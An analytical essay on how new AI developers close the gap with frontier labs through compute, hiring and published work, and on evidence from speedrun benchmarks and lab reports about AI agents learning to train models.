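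A lag also measures only the age of the model a follower has matched, and reaching today's best model can take the follower much longer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, the same as GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. By scaling01's projection, Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 announcement. Rankings can also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by mid-September as other developers released new models.

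Leaders also keep models to themselves for a while. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, while the public got the similar Fable 5 only in June. If followers release their models sooner after training, comparing release dates makes them look several months closer to the leaders than they are.

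### What lag a compute shortage would cause by itself

Some lag is unavoidable for a developer with less compute, however good its know-how. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fivefold every year, and better methods triple what each FLOP achieves. Their effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows fifteenfold a year. A follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute is where the leaders were L years ago, with 15 raised to the power L equal to 10. This gives

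L = ln 10 / ln 15 = 2.303 / 2.708 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

If methods improve sixfold a year instead, effective compute grows thirtyfold, and the lag is ln 10 / ln 30 = 0.68 years, or about 8 months. Faster progress shortens the lag because the leaders were at a tenth of their present level more recently.

Epoch AI's data provide a rough check on the assumed rate of improvement in methods. In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B equalled the original GPT-4 on the index with an estimated one-seventh of the training compute. That implies roughly a fivefold improvement a year if measured from GPT-4's release 15 months earlier, or threefold if measured from when OpenAI finished training it, about 22 months earlier. This is only one pair of models, but the result is within or close to the assumed range.

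The next table applies the calculation to three Chinese models, using the threefold figure. It compares their training compute with Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5. The last column gives the age of the leading models with similar scores on Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Share of GPT-5's training compute | Lag expected from compute, months | Observed lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | 1/16 | 12 | About 8 |
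| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 1/11 | 11 | 8 to 9 |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 1/9 | 10 | About 10 |

A shorter lag than expected could mean that a developer has better methods than the leaders, saved compute by distillation, or prepared well for the tests. A longer lag would suggest weaker methods or a long wait since the developer's last release. DeepSeek's lag is four months shorter than expected, which fits its reputation for efficiency, but the errors are too large to be sure. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5's compute could be off by a factor of three in either direction, which would move every expected lag by about five months. OpenAI may also have used more compute for the models it released after GPT-5.

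For simplicity, the calculation assumes that growth is steady, that scores depend only on effective compute, and that both sides release their models equally promptly. Its most doubtful assumption is that a follower with a tenth of the leader's total compute also uses a tenth as much for its final training run. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for the final run, while a follower has 10 and uses 3. The follower's run is only 3.3 times smaller, which by itself would put it about five months behind. But the follower has only 7 units left for experiments and everything else, while the leader has 90. If this leaves the follower's methods half as efficient as the leader's, the lag rises to about eight months. A developer short of compute can therefore fall behind in know-how too, as probably happened at Mistral.

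In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That would be about the lag expected from a tenfold shortage of compute. It would not show that distillation had been compensating for the shortage, because export controls would reduce compute at the same time.

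### Epoch AI's case for compute, and a reply

Epoch AI argues that compute matters most in deciding who can compete at the frontier. If one developer has ten times as much compute as another and both adopt the same improvement, the gap between them remains tenfold. To narrow the gap, the developer with less compute has to gain more than its rivals do from inventing, copying or distilling.

Epoch AI doubts that a follower with less compute can gain more from inventing new methods than the leaders do. Rich developers can test more ideas and pay for more of the best researchers, and some new methods save proportionally more compute in larger runs. The transformer (the design behind modern language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Copying gives followers no great advantage either, because the leaders also read DeepSeek's papers and hire from poorer organisations.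 Even a follower that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders moved on. Only distillation clearly helps followers more, and Epoch AI thinks it reduces the compute they need by less than tenfold.

xAI and DeepSeek provide the best reply. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's updated V3 of March 2025 scored 136.5 and Grok 3 scored 138.7, a difference well within the margin of error. xAI had used about a hundred times as much training compute. If compute decided the matter, Grok 3 should have been far ahead. Epoch AI acknowledges that the Grok models were probably inefficient for their size. The comparison covers only the finished models, however, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much compute its experiments took.

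Meta's Llama 4 is a weaker counterexample than the size of its cluster suggests. Epoch AI estimates that training Maverick, the better of the two released models, took only about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek V3. Meta never released the much larger Behemoth.

Spillovers are also more one-sided at the beginning. In 2023 DeepSeek could learn from everything that Google and Meta had published, while they had almost nothing to learn from DeepSeek. This advantage shrinks as a follower catches up, because it has less left to copy and its own inventions become worth copying. That would explain why several poorer developers quickly got within a year of the leaders and then stopped gaining much. Compute seems to matter more for taking the lead than for getting close. xAI had the largest cluster when it reached the frontier, and Anthropic had raised billions of dollars.

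### Patterns and exceptions

Hiring veterans of other labs did not clearly help developers produce their first competitive model sooner. Teams with people from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Meta took between 7 and 26 months, while DeepSeek took 12 months with almost no such people. But both developers that reached the frontier had these veterans from the start. Thinking Machines, Reflection and Safe Superintelligence had them too. The first two have not reached the frontier, and as far as outsiders can tell, neither has Safe Superintelligence.

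Published work fits the dates of the first models better. Anthropic, founded in 2021, took 26 months to release its first model, Inflection took 15, and the three developers that started in spring 2023 and have clear dates took 7 to 12. By the time those three started, Meta had described LLaMA and released its parameters. However, ChatGPT had also made it easier to raise money, and Anthropic had deliberately held back its first model. The pattern also didn't continue, since Thinking Machines had far more published work to draw on in 2025 and still took 17 months to release Inkling. Reasoning models spread to four developers before anyone had published a full recipe for training them.

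Repeated training runs helped most of the developers that came close to the frontier. DeepSeek, for example, built V3 on designs it had already tested in smaller models. But Meta's Llama 4 failed even though the three generations before it had succeeded. Zhipu has released GLM models since March 2021, but CAISI (2026) found that even GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, was behind the American frontier.

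### The limits of twelve cases

Twelve cases are too few to establish even the clearest of these patterns. Eight of the developers started with people from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Meta, and two of those eight reached the frontier, while none of the other four did. If the two successes were distributed at random, the chance of both being among the eight would be (8 × 7) / (12 × 11), or 42%. The pattern would disappear if either DeepSeek or Moonshot reached the frontier. Several of the companies that haven't reached it are also young and may still do so.

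The selection favours developers that people still write about. 01.AI, a Chinese company, released Yi-34B in November 2023, and the model scored within about a point of Mixtral on Epoch AI's index. The company had caught up with GPT-3.5 about as fast as Mistral did, but few accounts of catching up include it. Start-ups that hired veterans and failed before releasing anything are even easier to miss, and counting them would lower the success rate of start-ups that hired veterans.

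The cases also don't separate the effects of each channel, because developers tended to get experienced people, money and chips at the same time. DeepSeek and Mistral are the closest to a fair comparison, since they started a month apart with very different people. But DeepSeek's owner already had 10,000 chips, while Mistral had none.

Much of the information needed for such a comparison is unavailable because developers rarely disclose how much compute their experiments used, how many large runs failed, or which employees recognised a fault and where they had seen it before.

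## What the record implies for AI systems that learn to train models

Leading laboratories are handing more of their research to AI systems. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such a system would need training know-how, and how new human developers acquired theirs is a rough guide to how it might do so.

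An AI system has a head start on published work, because its pretraining text includes much of what DeepSeek and the open teams had to read. It can learn more by running experiments, if its developer pays for the chips. Know-how that passes only between people looks hardest for it to acquire. DeepSeek is the most encouraging precedent for automation, since it came close to the frontier with almost no veterans. But its staff could remember their mistakes from one year to the next. An AI agent has to keep such lessons in written notes, unless its developer trains them into the next model.

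### Reproducing an improvement from a description

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records (METR 2026). Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas a further 3.0 times and new ones a further 1.6 times. At this scale, a system that could reliably apply published work would have most of what it needed to achieve such a speed-up.

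Early AI agents could not reproduce known improvements in training speed. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code for one training-speed record and asked them to match the next, for 19 pairs of records. Some agents got no hint, while others got a description of the improvement as pseudocode (an outline of the program), ordinary text, a miniature research paper, or a combination of these. The score was the share of the speed-up that the agent recovered. If the record had fallen from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it scored 50%.

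Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of four models, recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three kinds of hint. With only the miniature paper, it recovered 12% to 25%, depending on how it searched for solutions. Human entrants also struggled to work from papers, and the Stanford team that trained small GPT-2 models learned more from code than from papers. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

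### Learning by experiment

Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones do much better. Prime Intellect, the start-up that supplied Arcee's cluster, tested two agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps and lets contestants change only the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The one using Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But both agents depended on ideas that people were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required original ideas, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

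In August Prime Intellect repeated the test with 18 models and no internet access. The models started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was then 2,600. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. Again, no model found a fundamentally new method. Their training text probably contained similar ideas, so the result combines know-how from papers with trial and error.

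Most models tried similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or mistook their own bugs for flaws in the idea. Prime Intellect also deliberately left out of the instructions that comparing two recipes on the same random seed reveals smaller differences without extra compute. Repeating a run with the same seed gives a slightly different result, because the chips' calculations are not perfectly repeatable, but results vary much more between seeds. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agents learned this minor piece of know-how by doing the work.

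Agents did less well in other tests. In Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench*, they recovered only 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their compute on tuning settings. *AI4AI-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an agent four hours on a GPU to improve the training algorithm in an existing research project. Agents sometimes succeeded, but not reliably. METR (2026) estimated in July that human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement in the speedrun. In its preliminary tests, people were better value than agents for budgets above a threshold somewhere between zero and $3,000.

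The most dramatic figures come from a test in which Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. The results show rapid progress in one part of the engineering, where a program can check every attempt.

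### Judging which results matter

Most research has no such automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its earlier data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude and separate credit for GPUs. The original authors graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

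The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing rented GPU machines that kept crashing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents gave the fatal objections about as much weight as the minor ones, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Collins's laser builders had a similar problem when they had all the details but did not know which ones mattered.

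A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model for this purpose, because Anthropic limits what it can do in frontier AI research.

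Anthropic has measured a narrower kind of judgement. It had its models suggest the next step at 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are evidently useful as a second opinion, but a laboratory that always followed them would override many good decisions.

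### What insiders can read and copies can share

An AI system inside a laboratory can read the laboratory's code, training logs and internal discussions, which no outside entrant can. For example, a system that could read the open Slack channels of Tom Brown's old group at OpenAI could have learned some of the know-how that Anthropic's founders took with them. Logs are especially valuable because they record failures, which papers usually omit and finished code does not show.

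Anthropic describes a case where this kind of access helped. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours, instead of the two to three days Anthropic says it would normally have taken. This is the company's own example, and the fault was easy to notice. Silent faults, like the one that made Hugging Face restart SmolLM3, are a harder test. An AI system has found one in at least one small case. METR reports that a system called Station discovered that the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

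Human researchers often don't write down why they distrusted a result, but agents leave much fuller records. Prime Intellect published the logs of its 10,000 runs along with the agents' notes, so later systems can study what failed. As agents do more of the research, more of the know-how will probably be written down.

Copies of a system can also share what one of them learns, though a summary may not be enough. During Prime Intellect's May experiment, the Claude agent had got down to 3,100 steps and OpenAI's Codex agent to 3,296 when each wrote down its best directions for the other. Codex then improved to 3,205, still well behind Claude. In a later round, both agents started with the records of both earlier searches and finished only three steps apart. This is a single comparison between two different models, but it suggests that agents, like people, learn more from full access to earlier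 work than from advice about it.

Anthropic also had a group of agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and let them share findings. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

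### Few chances at full scale

Small experiments are cheap enough for an agent to afford thousands of mistakes. One speedrun attempt at the record time of 1.43 minutes takes 0.19 chip-hours, or about 40 cents at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, enough for about 15 million such attempts. A thousand copies of an AI system could plan a run like V3 together, but they would all have to wait nearly two months for the same result.

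Some discoveries made in small models do carry over to large ones. The optimiser Muon came from the speedrun, and Moonshot and Zhipu later used it in very large models. But Moonshot's trouble with Muon appeared in a medium-sized test, and DeepSeek's first large gains from reinforcement learning came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. An agent that had practised only on small models would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

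| Evidence | Scale | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, speedrun descriptions | 124 million parameters, 8 chips | Turning a description into working code |
| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | 124 million parameters, 8 chips | Running and interpreting small experiments |
| Anthropic, training-code task | A small model | Making training code faster |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Hundreds of GPU-hours | Choosing experiments and judging results |
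| Anthropic, crash investigation | Tens of thousands of training jobs | Diagnosing one fault on a real cluster |

Only the crash investigation involved training at a leading laboratory's normal scale, and it was not a controlled test. OpenAI has made the more direct claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' capabilities and safety does not mention this. No published test has required an AI system to plan a large pretraining run, keep it stable and decide when to stop it.

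### The argument over unwritten know-how

Some writers expect tacit knowledge to hold AI systems back. Barak (2026), writing about laboratory science, argues that adding lab notebooks and troubleshooting forums to the training data won't help much, because people acquire such knowledge by doing and rarely write it down. The Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* draws on Polanyi and Collins to make a related argument, that a model trained on the scientific literature learns what worked but not the full story of why and how.

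Both write about science in general, and the argument is weaker for training models, because an AI system can start a training run, read the error curve and try again, even though it can't move a capacitor closer to an electrode. It can therefore learn by doing, as the agents did when they discovered how much repeated runs vary.

*The AI research experimentation problem*, from the investment firm Amplify Partners, argues that testing is the bottleneck because researchers already have thousands of untested ideas. On this view, agents that can propose ideas and write the code will not speed up progress much by themselves. This objection is harder to answer because making the agents smarter does not add chips, although agents with better judgement would waste less time on the existing ones.

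Anthropic takes the opposite view of judgement. It says that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. Even if they never do, each researcher could direct far more work. Anthropic concedes that a great researcher's judgement might not come from more data and compute, but it thinks progress is unlikely to stall. Anthropic sells these systems, and much of its evidence is internal.

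The entrants' history mostly supports Anthropic's description of the work. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot all learned by scaling up and fixing what broke, and nothing in their accounts suggests that only a person could have done it. But they needed a series of large runs spread over years. AI systems will probably speed up the small experiments and the search for faults well before they shorten that series by much.

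These systems may also change which developers can catch up. Any entrant can pay for an agent that can draw on the published literature and do competent engineering, which makes experienced engineers less of a bottleneck. But only the leaders can give their agents years of private logs from frontier runs. If those logs matter more than general engineering skill, automated research will make the leaders harder to catch.
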